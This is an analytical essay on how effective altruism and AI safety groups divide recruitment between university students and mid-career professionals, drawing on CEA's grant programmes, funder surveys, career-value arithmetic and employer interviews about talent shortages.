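# Students or mid-career professionals: whom AI safety and effective altruism groups should recruit

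## The kinds of groups and how CEA has divided its support among them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. It was also an early source of people and money for AI safety, which aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Both grow through field-building, which means bringing people in and preparing them to contribute, as distinct from doing the research or policy work itself. A field-builder might run an introductory course, organise a conference, advise someone on changing career, or pay the leader of a local group.

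Some people who do this work favour recruiting university students, who have not yet settled on a career. Others favour mid-career professionals, often with ten or more years of experience, who already have skills that employers in the field want. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) funds and advises EA groups and runs the movement's main conferences. Since 2018 it has had to decide several times how to divide its money and staff time between university groups and city and national groups, and it has not settled on one answer.

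### University, city, national and professional groups

A university group recruits students, usually as a registered club with a stall at the freshers' fair. Its main activity is the introductory fellowship, a course of readings and discussions lasting about eight weeks. Organisers also talk one-to-one with keen members, run career workshops and send people to conferences.

City groups serve anyone who lives close enough to turn up regularly, whatever their age or job. A quiet one holds a monthly social; a busy one has talks, book clubs and career guidance every week or two. National groups act as an umbrella. They advise local organisers, translate texts, answer the press, help members give tax-deductibly and keep a website for people who live nowhere near a local group. Professional groups form around an occupation or an employer, as at Microsoft, where staff started their own. (Confusingly,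 CEA also uses "professional" for any city or national group with paid staff, whatever its members do for a living.)

One organiser can rarely serve all these people well. Students and working adults want different venues, hours and styles of event, and a newcomer with a job may not feel welcome at a meeting in a campus café. EA Netherlands is an example of who joins groups off campus. Its two staff support about 750 active members and 16 local groups, and the members are mostly working professionals, with a median age of 32. The kind of group a funder pays for therefore strongly affects the age of the people it reaches.

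Paid organisers are also scarce. Rothman and Gledhill (2022) report in *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update* that 36% of "highly engaged" EAs had a funded organiser in their city. CEA uses the term for people who take substantial action because of EA ideas, such as changing career. In the six months covered by the update, CEA's new grants to city and national groups paid for the equivalent of 8.3 full-time posts.

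### From open grants to a short list, 2018–2021

CEA began paying organisers systematically through the Community Building Grants (CBG) programme. *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018) offered grants of between $5,000 and $100,000. By default, a full-time organiser would receive $35,000 for living costs and $10,000 for expenses. CEA believed that a few large, established groups produced far more than the average group, so it preferred strengthening the best groups to spreading small sums widely. It also thought EA was shorter of skilled people than of money, and that paying organisers could bring in more of them.

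The same announcement explained why CEA had hesitated. People good enough to run a group usually have other good options, and CEA had not been sure that organising was a better use of their time. It also worried that the first stable group in a city tends to keep out later, better ones, and that a salaried leader makes this worse.

CEA's share of the work then grew. By July 2019, the two other organisations that had supported groups had moved on to other priorities (Glass, *Update on CEA's group support and EA Community Building Grants*, 2019). A year later, CEA stopped taking new applications so that it could improve how it assessed grants and evaluated their impact (CEA, *EA Community Building Grants*, 2020).

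When the programme reopened in 2021, CEA listed nine countries (Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland) and seven cities (Berlin, Boston, London, New York, Oxford, the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington DC). Nine of these 16 places already had a grant. CEA also named 17 "focus universities", of which 13 were in the United States, three in Britain (Oxford, Cambridge and the London School of Economics) and one in Hong Kong.

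CEA used different criteria for its lists of places and universities. It chose places by the number of highly engaged EAs already living there, which it estimated from survey data and attendance at virtual events. The one exception was India, where CEA was confident that building a larger EA presence was a high priority. It chose universities mainly for their record of producing influential graduates, such as Nobel laureates, politicians and major philanthropists, but also gave some weight to rankings, regions of growing influence and the quality of the existing group.

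A commenter named Mathias accepted the focus on universities but objected to the choice of locations. Mathias argued that a group's success depends heavily on its founders, and that the big groups had grown because they were run by capable people, who needed little besides money. Mathias thought CEA's time would do more in populous, well-educated cities where EA had for some reason stayed small: Seattle, Austin, Warsaw, Moscow and Copenhagen.

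CEA conceded most of this. It agreed that it had no reason to think Austin or Warsaw had less potential than Stockholm or Prague. It defended the list by saying that roughly half of the communities on it had no paid organiser, and that it wanted to fill those posts before looking elsewhere. When another commenter asked why CEA did not hire more staff and cover more places, CEA answered that working out a model in a few locations first would let it expand faster later. Meanwhile, groups not on the list could apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which makes grants to projects that support the EA community.

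### The campus programme closes and returns, 2021–2025

Later in 2021, CEA replaced CBG on campuses with the Campus Specialist programme, which lasted about a year. The programme asked recruits to spend at least two years founding and growing a "Campus Centre" at a focus university.

CEA ended the programme in 2022, and the head of its Groups team explained why. The team had tried to serve three audiences at once: advanced groups at focus universities, new university groups, and city and national groups. It had done worst with the first. In January 2022 it asked full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate the support they received on a scale of 1 to 7. CEA's services averaged 4.2 and those of outside organisations 5.1. The comparison is rough, since CEA split its own services into finer categories and had not aimed all of them at these organisers. The other two audiences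 were much happier. New university groups rated their programme 9.1 out of 10. Among city and national grantees, the net promoter score rose from +28 to +65. This score measures how readily users would recommend a service, on a scale from −100 to +100.

CEA also worried that it had discouraged others from experimenting by appearing to own the field. It handed responsibility for paying student organisers to Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, and insisted that the move was tactical and did not mean it valued campus work less.

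That spring, Rothman and Gledhill wrote that an internal analysis had found the impact of EA Israel, one of the strongest city and national groups, comparable to that of EA Oxford, one of the strongest groups at a focus university. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two kinds of group, but it covers only one pair, both chosen for their strength, and CEA did not describe its method. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that supporting a group at a top university is always the better use of money.

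The arrangement with Open Philanthropy lasted until the end of 2024. Open Philanthropy (2024) announced that it would stop taking applications from EA-focused university groups after 31 December and that CEA would fund them again. Open Philanthropy continued to pay the expenses of AI safety student groups and stipends for their graduate student organisers, but it stopped paying stipends to undergraduate organisers. In 2023, CEA had considered a support track for university AI safety organisers.

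By then CEA was already supporting groups at top universities again. In autumn 2024 it described a pilot with 15 organisers from ten groups: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. All ten had been on the 2021 list, and CEA gave the same reason for choosing them, that these universities produce an unusual share of future leaders, thinkers and philanthropists. By June 2027 CEA wants at least ten groups at top universities to be working at an exceptional level, each reliably helping eight or more highly engaged people per graduating class to take significant action on EA principles. It also hopes that 50 or more students will finish an introductory fellowship at each group every year, and that each group will have a written handover process for when its leaders leave. The groups are to be "principles-first", meaning that they teach EA's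 general ideas and let students choose among AI safety, animal welfare, global development and other causes.

Joris, who ran the university team, added that he found it sad that a small fraction of people had such outsized chances to shape the world. But since they did, he wrote, CEA should try to reach them.

### Growth, and a bootcamp for career changers

The pilot fitted the strategy that Zach and Oscar, CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, published in March 2025. CEA would work for EA as a whole rather than become an AI organisation, and its first aim would be growth. It had chosen to put growth aside in 2024 while it rebuilt after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor.

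Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) reported in *CEA is growing again* that the number of people at every level of engagement grew by 20–25% in 2025, exceeding a target of 7.5–10%. In the pilot university groups, the number of highly engaged members rose from 36 to 84, and the number finishing introductory fellowships rose from 113 to 235. CEA added groups to the programme during the year, which may explain some of the increase. The 2027 target is for graduates who have taken significant action, which is a different measure from highly engaged members.

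These figures exclude city and national groups. Li and colleagues left CBG out of the growth model because CEA had not tried to expand it in 2025 and because its data were poor. Grants start at different times of year, and groups report on the previous year. CEA's spending on CBG fell by 22% in 2025.

CEA's new support for people further into working life was mostly online. In 2025 it launched an intensive four-day bootcamp to help participants move into a high-impact career. The courses team had considered building on its usual eight-week format but chose the shorter one after studying what users needed. Li and colleagues saw signs of promise but gave no separate results for the bootcamp and did not break participants down by age or seniority, so it is unclear how many were established professionals. The number of graduates across all CEA's online courses rose from 561 to 769. A bootcamp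 like this can at least reach someone in a city with no organiser, and CEA can repeat it without finding a gifted leader each time.

In *Building sustainable momentum*, Zach and Oscar (2026) set a lower goal of 10–15% growth for 2026 while CEA prepares for more ambitious growth from 2027. They want the later growth to come mainly from people who are changing careers or already doing useful work, because impact shows at those stages.

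### The March 2026 decision

Naomi N (2026) announced on 26 March, in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*, that CEA would keep funding its city and national groups but stop most of the other help it gave them. The 2026 grantees are AI Safety India and EA groups in Australia, France, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, New York and Washington DC. Nine of the ten EA groups cover places on the 2021 list. Neither Warsaw nor Copenhagen has joined the grantees.

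The money still comes from Coefficient Giving, and CEA expects no change in the standard groups must meet. EA Funds, a grantmaker that merged into CEA in mid-2025, takes over evaluating the grants and will keep them separate from EAIF's. CEA has ended its regular check-ins with grantees and no longer writes resources for them. Grantees now run the coordination calls and the shared Slack workspace themselves, and people outside CEA are planning an event to replace the retreat.

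CEA's reasons were about scale. Its regional conferences, known as EAGx, had spread because organisers could follow a standard model anywhere. CEA tried to draft a similar playbook for city and national groups, but no common model emerged because the best groups did quite different things. A group's results also depended strongly on the quality of its leader. CEA had also concluded that most of the programme's impact came through the grants, while the support took up a lot of a small team's time. It still thinks a replicable city group is possible and has considered starting one in-house, though not soon.

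CEA acknowledged several drawbacks. Some grantees had asked for more guidance and would now get less. Strong organisers might become harder to recruit and keep; CEA expected a negative effect but could not estimate its size. Groups would have fewer chances to learn from one another. With less contact between grantees and grantmakers, good ideas might go unfunded and rejections might come as a surprise, which CEA said had happened before.

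The sharpest response came the same day from a commenter called pete, who suspected measurability bias, a tilt towards work whose results are easy to count. Pete wrote that encouragement and accountability for leaders are two crucial drivers of a group's success, and that the most successful leaders provide both for their members even though they do not scale. Pete expected the decision to lead to weaker groups and slower growth, but would not call it wrong without knowing what else the team would do with the time.

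This argument has some merit. Naomi N gave no figures for the finding that most of the impact comes through the grants. If results depend on who leads a group, then coaching, retreats and help with hiring are well targeted, and city and national organisers had rated these services much more highly by 2022. CEA's core staff also grew from 42 to 66 in 2025, although some of that increase came from absorbing other teams, and Zach and Oscar still called staffing a bottleneck. But CEA does have a real difficulty, because it wants many more people in EA and cannot easily get them from a programme that works differently in every city and only as well as the person in charge.

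Jessica McCurdy wrote more bluntly about the trade-off in *Growing requires growth* (2026), which she drafted earlier in the year and published only after deciding to leave CEA. As director of community growth, she had moved much of the Groups team's capacity to the growth project, "and the Groups team suffered", but she stood by the choice. Her successor will oversee groups, courses, online work and events together.

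In April the new director of EA Funds said that the next head of EAIF will also run a "streamlined" CBG, and began recruiting for the role. CBG remains closed to new applicants, so an organiser in Warsaw who wants a salary must apply to EAIF. Besceli's *Marginal funding at EAIF* reports that the fund gave EA groups $375,700 in 2024. At CBG's 2018 default rate, that would pay for about eight full-time organisers worldwide.

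## The case for concentrating on students

CEA has repeatedly focused on top universities because of an argument it set out most fully in 2021, when it was hiring for the short-lived Campus Specialist programme. CEA wrote that existential risk, global poverty and factory farming need more talented and altruistic people working on them full-time, and that hundreds of thousands of such people study at the world's top universities. Students are still working out what they care about, and most will never again seriously consider so many careers. An organiser who persuades a 20-year-old may influence their choice of master's degree and the rest of their career.

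CEA published a statement of support from Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. Speaking as a longtermist, someone who gives great weight to effects on the far future, Zabel thought top universities might be the best setting for EA recruitment. In Zabel's view, no other setting brings so many gifted and soon-to-be influential people together for so long at "the critical age for taking on new values and career plans". Zabel generally advised strong community builders to recruit people rather than earn money to donate, even if they could give more than $500,000 a year.

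Students can also try things with little commitment. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, a 2025 account of the AI safety group at Georgia Tech, describes a track the group ran at the university's main AI hackathon. About half of those who submitted an entry later took the group's introductory course or became engaged members. Changing direction is also much easier for a student than for a parent with a mortgage. Adam Kaufman joined an AI safety reading group at Harvard, took time off from his degree to work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and has stayed there.

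CEA thought the recruiters could be young as well. A recent graduate already knows which professors on their campus are friendly, which student societies to approach and how to explain an idea to people there, so they can be an expert at the job in their early twenties.

These arguments rest on what field-builders call the multiplier effect. Bergal (2026) gives a simple version in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Suppose you can spend some time either doing research or policy work yourself or getting an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of their life. Recruiting the friend nearly doubles what you achieve. Bergal, who makes grants for this kind of recruitment at Coefficient Giving, calls this the naive case, because it depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade people. The multiplier applies to recruits of any age, but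 advocates of student work add that students are easier to persuade and have longer careers ahead of them.

CEA's favourite example was Stanford, whose 2015 group included Zabel and several others who became prominent in EA. The group went quiet in 2016 and had one active member for a few years. CEA concluded that EA had probably lost several more people like them, though this is a guess, since nobody met the people in question. A commenter criticised CEA's list of former organisers with impressive careers, pointing out that many committed EAs have run a group at some point, and that enthusiasm and hard work could explain both the organising and the career. CEA accepted the criticism. The Stanford alumni, too, might have done well without the group.

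Commenters also disagreed about the focus on top universities. One said that American universities sort students so sharply that average admissions-test scores at the best are perhaps a standard deviation above those at the 50th best. Another replied that about a third of American Nobel laureates took their first degree outside the global top 100, and that the honours college at Penn State has scores similar to Princeton's and about half as many undergraduates. A third calculated that if a third of winners come from the top ten universities, a third from the next 90 and a third from everywhere else, the number of winners per university falls about tenfold from each group to the next. That favours cheaper outreach at lower-ranked universities, such as sending books, over ignoring them. CEA said the choice of list mattered little for the time being, since most of its focus universities did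 not yet have a specialist.

### What CEA thought ten recruits were worth

CEA also estimated the dollar value of campus work. It expected its best specialists to help create around ten highly engaged people a year. By its count, top campuses were then producing eight to ten, including any who would have become highly engaged anyway. CEA assumed that each recruit would add $2 million of value a year over a 40-year career, and it discounted future value at 20% a year.

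Discounting converts later benefits into their value today. At 20% a year, the $2 million that a recruit adds a year from now is worth $2 million ÷ 1.2, or about $1.67 million, and the $2 million added in the twentieth year is worth only about $52,000. The value of a whole career is the yearly value times the annuity factor, (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r, where r is the discount rate and n is the number of years. At 20% over 40 years, the factor is about 5.0, so each recruit is worth about $10 million and a cohort of ten about $100 million.

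CEA's own total was lower, around $80 million. It did not show its working, but taking a fifth off each successive year's value gives a factor of 4.0, which matches its figure. CEA then said the true number would be several times smaller once it allowed for counterfactuals (what the recruits would have done without the programme). If they would have done four-fifths as much good anyway, $100 million becomes $20 million. CEA's main claim, that a specialist could create tens of millions of dollars of value a year, therefore holds only if this adjustment divides the total by no more than about four or five.

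The figures in the following table are not CEA's. They apply the same formula to a shorter career and a lower discount rate.

| | At 20% a year (CEA's rate) | At 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Annuity factor, 40-year career | 5.0 | 23.1 |
| Annuity factor, 20-year career | 4.9 | 14.9 |
| Value lost if the career starts three years later | 42% | 8% |

At CEA's 20% discount rate, career length hardly matters. A 40-year career is worth about as much as a 20-year career that starts seven weeks earlier. At 3%, the 20-year career would have to start almost 15 years earlier to be worth as much. Suppose a student needs three years before doing useful work and then works for 40, while a professional can start at once but has only 20 years left. If both add the same value each year, the professional's career is worth nearly 70% more than the student's at 20%, but the student's is worth about 40% more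 at 3%.

A high discount rate makes sense for someone who thinks the most important work has to happen soon, but at such a rate the length of students' careers adds little to the case for recruiting them. At CEA's own rate, that case has to rest on how many able people a campus has and how open they are to persuasion.

The $2 million figure matters even more, and it is a guess. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises on high-impact careers, had roughly estimated that someone in one of the most impactful roles creates millions of dollars of value a year. CEA applied $2 million to every highly engaged graduate, although few people ever get one of those roles and hardly anyone starts in one. If the right figure is $100,000, ten recruits are worth $5 million, or $1 million after a fivefold cut. Even $1 million is far more than a specialist's starting salary, which CEA put at $66,900 to $80,000 in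 the United States, but it is less than the $3 million a year that CEA was fairly confident it would give a single campus by 2025 if a specialist found a good use for the money.

### What people in the field credit

Coefficient Giving has twice surveyed people in or near the field about what led them to it. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, the earlier survey and the one CEA relied on, covered 217 people whom the funder expected to have especially valuable careers from a longtermist point of view. On average, they had first heard of EA or similar ideas at about college age. They listed local groups most often among the biggest contributors to their impact, and university groups accounted for most of those mentions. The survey counted 66 groups, including place-based ones such as EA London, but the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of all the credit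 respondents gave to groups. This is good evidence for the best student groups but weak evidence for an ordinary campus group, because more than 60 groups shared the remaining credit.

Bergal reports the results of the 2023 survey of people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so in future. Respondents included staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and field-building organisations, along with promising people early in their careers. An open-ended question asked them to name the four most important influences on their current career path, and some named a partner or their own curiosity.

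Of 329 people, 82 (25%) named a university group, 66 (20%) named 80,000 Hours and 38 (12%) named one of CEA's EA conferences. The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, came next with 37 (11%). Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

The fifth entry in Bergal's table is "broad group", with 22 people (7%). This could be the figure for city and national groups, in which case university groups would have almost four times as many people. But Bergal does not define the label, and sorted the answers into categories that the post calls somewhat subjective. McCurdy's *Rekindling the Fire*, a set of slides for CEA, cites an unreleased Open Philanthropy survey in which respondents mentioned university groups more than any other community-building effort, and city and national groups also made the top ten. This is consistent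 with that reading of "broad group", but McCurdy does not give the counts or say which year's survey it was.

Even if the label means city and national groups, the comparison is weaker than it looks. Coefficient Giving found some of its respondents through the organisations it wanted to assess, and people answering a funder's survey may think first of things the funder pays for. Some early-career respondents were included for work they had not yet done, and a student group was probably still fresh in their minds. The sample also left out people whom a group had put off and people who had left the field.

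Past spending affects the results too. Funders had paid for a lot of campus organising by 2023, so more people had the chance to come across a student group than a well-run city group. The table also leaves out how much money and volunteer time each kind of group used. If university groups used four times as much as city groups, a four-to-one lead would mean the two were equally good value. Bergal acknowledges the problems with the sample and the priming, and warns that the answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022.

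It is also hard to tell how much difference any one influence made. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, credits the EA group at Cambridge, but also a novel he read at 14, a summer programme at 17 or 18 and a call with 80,000 Hours. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, is more certain that students in Harvard's AI safety group made the difference by pressing him to apply for things. Bergal chose these accounts and describes them as partly cherry-picked.

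### What AI safety groups have produced since

Many students now come to AI safety without passing through EA. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), by an organiser who had worked with groups at Stanford, MIT and Harvard, reported that AI safety programmes at MIT drew about five times as many applications as EA ones after similar publicity. The AI safety programmes also attracted more graduate students and professors, and around two dozen winners and top performers in international science and mathematics competitions. The organiser was unsure whether early enthusiasm would lead to long careers, since EA groups had a longer record. Rising public interest in AI might also make outreach less necessary.

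Newer results come from Kairos, an organisation founded in 2024 that funds and mentors student organisers. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that Kairos was taking over this work from Open Philanthropy. The number of organisers it supports has since grown from 15 a semester to more than 100. In 2026 Kairos searched its records with an AI agent, checked the matches by hand and found around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. It considers this a conservative count.

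Not all of the 80 came through student groups. Kairos also runs SPAR, a large remote research programme, and did not say how many came through each route or how many people had taken part in total. Kairos believes it was the main cause for a large share of them, partly because many had dealt with no other AI safety programme. But many recent applicants say AI news first caught their interest, and some of them might have found another way into the field.

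*Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, by Khire, yix and colleagues, reports that more than 15 of the group's members won paid fellowships or full-time jobs in what it calls an outlier year. It does not separate the jobs from the fellowships, many of which last only a few months. One member became chief of staff at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, after an organiser recruited him over dinner.

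About half of those who started the group's technical course were still attending at the end, compared with 85% for the policy course. Only two of the roughly 40 participants in a more demanding training scheme still work with the group. Khire and colleagues now advise other organisers to put their time into a few highly motivated people. Almost everyone at Georgia Tech who went on to a competitive fellowship, or who seems likely to stay in the field, had shown interest in AI safety early on. Focusing on such people makes the group's time go further, but they are also more likely to have found the field without the group.

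The same figures show that a campus group can reach many people who are not undergraduates. Of the about 169 places on the group's introductory courses over the year, undergraduates took 70, master's students 52, doctoral students 20 and people who were not students 27. The group is also the largest AI safety organisation in Atlanta, so it does some of the work of a city group.

Counting placements may be a poor way to judge a group. In *Two Buckets*, dhaniya, an organiser at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, writes that most field-building programmes lack good measures of impact and fall back on conference papers and career switches. By dhaniya's estimate, Cambridge has hundreds of technically excellent students who could carry out a research plan well, but people who can judge which plans are worth pursuing are much rarer, and finding one would be an outstanding success. A tally of 15 placements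 would not show whether any of those placed had that judgement.

### Whether students can be ready in time

Waiting for students to graduate makes less sense if advanced AI is close. CEA accepted this in 2021, when it told a commenter that someone who expected a pivotal moment within five to ten years might doubt that new recruits would contribute in time. It thought campus work could still be worthwhile on a horizon of 15 to 20 years.

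A commenter on Bergal's post made the objection more sharply in 2026. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, and guessed that perhaps half of the people who take up AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at AI research. The commenter concluded that field-builders should already be putting less effort into beginners. Others replied that people can also help through policy work and public communication, where the objection applies much less. Another replied that newcomers, including some university students, often do useful work within a year, so only outreach to schoolchildren loses much of its value.

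Kairos once shared the worry and considered redirecting much of its work. When it started, it thought its most promising participants would take one to three years to have an impact. It now estimates five to nine months, so it is expanding its support for university groups. Cutting the wait from two years to seven months raises a recruit's value by nearly 30% under the discounting formula above, using CEA's 20% rate.

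The new estimate covers only the strongest participants, roughly the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% in the programme for student organisers. Kairos did not define impact or publish the several lines of evidence behind the estimate. An average member of a student group presumably takes longer to have an impact, and many employers want experience that no student has.

Individual careers vary just as widely. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week at university in 2015. He began AI safety research on the side in 2022 and founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, in 2023. A first-year student who followed the same timetable from 2026 would start an organisation in 2034. Kaufman, by contrast, was working in the field before he finished his degree.

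Kairos thinks people are moving faster mainly because they feel more urgency. Some students are dropping out of university to start work, and some people are leaving well-paid jobs in other industries to retrain.

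## The case for recruiting mid-career professionals

People who retrain after ten years in another industry already have skills that a student would need years to acquire. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post from late summer 2026, argues that AI safety should seek them out. By its count, between 1,100 and a few thousand people work on existential risks from AI, while the Nature Conservancy alone employs 3,000 to 4,000. The post argues that the field most needs people in communications, operations and management, and that mid-career professionals have spent years doing those jobs. Recruiters can also see what these people have run, written or won, and approach them directly instead of waiting for applications. Mid-career professionals have fewer working years left than students, but the additional later years a student offers count for little at the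 20% discount rate CEA used for campus work.

The post estimates that such a person could learn enough about AI safety from a week of reading and a weekend workshop. It argues that the existing courses and fellowships for newcomers suit them badly. A typical fellowship lasts about three months, pays far less than an established career and promises no job at the end, so it is unreasonable to expect someone to resign for one.

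### A workshop, a grant and a co-founder

The post would start with invitations, on the model of Praxis, a weekend that Chanden Climaco and Saul Munn planned for August 2026 at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the guests as 40 of the best debaters of the past two decades, including 20 national champions. The organisers chose them from competition results rather than taking applications, sent them some reading, and ran two days of talks and discussions with people from the field. Afterwards they helped interested guests with applications and pointed them to particular openings.

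The post suggests doing the same for mathematicians, physicists and communications professionals. It advises organisers to cover several dangers, because a guest bored by technical alignment may still be worried by the risk of smallpox. It recommends skipping the field's internal disputes, which a motivated newcomer can learn about later.

Guests who decide to move would then receive a career transition grant. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and Coefficient Giving already make such grants. The grant covers the cost of the move and reassures someone leaving a good job that people in the field want them. Finally, organisers would match the newcomer with a co-founder or a team of advisers who know what needs building, so that a good manager does not have to work out a strategy alone.

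Praxis is a better test of headhunting than of the case for recruiting mid-career professionals, because someone who won a championship in 2026 may still be a student. Winning debates is also weak evidence that a person can run an organisation.

A commenter on the post doubted that a week and a weekend would be enough, except perhaps for someone in operations who could learn the rest at work. The commenter also defended some of the obstacles that the post wants to remove, arguing that a pay cut and an uncertain three months put off people who are not really committed, whom organisers cannot identify before a workshop. The commenter granted that family obligations stop some committed people too. Another worry was that debaters might persuade the field to adopt the wrong strategy. The commenter thought the post's case was strongest if AI systems will soon be improving themselves. The field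 might then accept some lasting damage to its community in return for quick help, but it should do so knowingly.

### What employers are short of

Employers say they cannot find enough people, though they differ in whom they want. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that the main limit on AI safety research was talent, not money. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, adds that METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes said METR could raise the money to grow.

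The METR staff quoted there did not ask for senior people in particular. Neev Parikh, a researcher, wanted ten times as many people in the field. Chris Painter, METR's president, thought clearer regulation might draw staff from AI companies, which pay similar salaries but also give shares. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes such a move. METR's shortage supports the case for recruiting mid-career professionals only if METR would also hire people from outside the field.

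MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships for AI safety researchers, has clearer evidence that senior people are scarce. In the last quarter of 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many talented juniors were arriving, but technical organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise them. Each supervisor can take on a limited number of people before quality drops, so organisations prefer to hire those who need little supervision. The organisations also expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Senior engineers were already benefiting more than juniors from AI tools, because they could see when the generated code was badly designed.

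One more supervisor makes room for several more juniors, so students and senior recruits are partly complements. But these organisations want supervisors with research taste (a sense of which questions in AI safety are worth pursuing), which people don't learn from a long career in a field like logistics. Outside experience is more directly useful in governance, where the main gap was first-hand knowledge of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know how agencies and legislatures work. MATS held fewer governance interviews, so this finding is less secure. AI companies also want experienced software engineers to build safety measures into their products, but they mostly fill those posts from their existing staff.

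Outside managers could at least free up researchers' time. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes a field with many early-career people and few seasoned managers, where experienced staff sometimes have to manage whether or not they are good at it. Training programmes are not correcting this shortage of managers. The guide cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, while only about 300 will complete fellowships for other kinds of work. IAPS, a policy organisation, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it.

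New laws could add to the demand. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reported in November that there were too few skilled people to carry out the outside audits that several American bills would require. The strictest bill, in Massachusetts, calls for yearly compliance audits and a separate evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. The work involves both technical questions and corporate governance, and someone who has audited banks might already know a good deal about governance.

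### Why employers turn experienced applicants away

Experienced people who do apply often fail at an early stage, even for jobs more junior than the ones they hold. Gergő Gáspár, who writes a blog on field-building, had talked to dozens of them at EA conferences. His post *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (gergo, 2025) suggests that many have the skills but lack context, meaning familiarity with the field's ideas, organisations and people. One highly skilled newcomer applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, was rejected in the first round and could not see why. The applicant told Gáspár "Oh, I get it now" after attending an EA conference.

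gergo thinks context matters less in operations, communications, information security and hands-on technical research than in field-building, strategy, management and fundraising from the field's own donors. This supports only part of the mid-career argument, which counts management among the skills that outsiders can bring. For senior posts that need a lot of context, he expects employers to prefer a less experienced insider to a veteran who might argue with them about which risks matter.

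He is optimistic that newcomers can catch up quickly by reading and going to conferences. Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was speaking personally, replied that preparing for senior jobs can take much longer. A venture capitalist might have the skills to make grants but would still need to learn the strengths and weaknesses of different approaches and who else was funding them. If Rowlands is right, people who become interested in grantmaking at a weekend workshop will need more training before they can do it.

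References are another obstacle for professionals. The employers whom MATS Research interviewed relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. A student who completes a fellowship leaves with a mentor who can endorse them, while a professional's twenty years of excellent references may all come from people the employer has never heard of.

Many jobs are also never posted on a job board. gergo guessed that 30–50% of paid roles in the movement bypass open hiring. Employers ask their contacts for names, volunteers and contractors become staff, and some people raise money for their own projects. Conor Barnes estimated in reply that more than 80% of senior hires happen without a public advertisement, compared with about 20% of junior ones.

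All these figures are impressions, and nobody has counted. They are compatible if between a sixth and a half of all hires are senior, because Barnes's two estimates then give an overall share of unadvertised jobs of 30–50%. On those estimates, someone who relies on advertisements misses one in five junior jobs and at least four in five senior ones.

Some employers are trying to hire more widely. David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, wrote that he did not care whether applicants knew the field's jargon, personalities or events, but they did have to take seriously the risks and the possibility that advanced AI is fairly close. When pressed, he said a candidate should understand that AI might develop very fast but need not know the phrase "takeoff speed". He thought EA and AI safety groups had hired too many insiders, and warned job-seekers that his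 view might be unusual.

Geoffrey Miller thought the discussion had missed two simpler explanations, age and politics. He had often met younger people in EA who assumed older ones were closed-minded or hard to work with. He also thought employers look for left-leaning, secular and globalist values that have no logical connection to AI safety. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, said this account of ageism did not match his experience. He had to learn how a younger community talks, but found it much like any other change of field.

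Two people's experiences cannot show how common age bias is, but gergo's own explanation includes age bias. He expects hiring managers to assume that older candidates are harder to persuade, and he thinks this is probably true on average.

### What applicants and employers told interviewers

A set of interviews published in 2026 covers 18 experienced professionals making serious efforts to enter AI safety, and seven leaders and recruiters already in it. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as technology, law, government and health care. Most came to the interviews through an earlier article on the same subject, so people with complaints are probably overrepresented. The results also do not separate those who had found work from those still looking.

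Thirteen people called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made. Most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. One went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven no longer felt able to keep investing in the move, and five were putting their energy into their own projects. Three had received a transition grant or a paid fellowship.

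Three people also said they could afford the change themselves but knew others who could not. Friction may screen out people who are less committed, as the commenter on the headhunting post hoped, but it also screens out people who don't have enough savings to make the change.

One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Some applicants sent CVs tailored implausibly well to the advertisement and then could not discuss the experience listed on them. Even genuine CVs were not always a good guide to performance. At one organisation, candidates with impressive operations CVs did badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. This is a problem for a strategy of inviting people based on their record.

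Some of the difficulty lies in judging credentials from outside the field, which three organisations had trouble doing. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. In a reply to the findings, someone with more than 20 years in public health said several people had told them that former government staff are too rigid for AI safety. Yet the governance employers MATS interviewed were looking for people who had worked in government.

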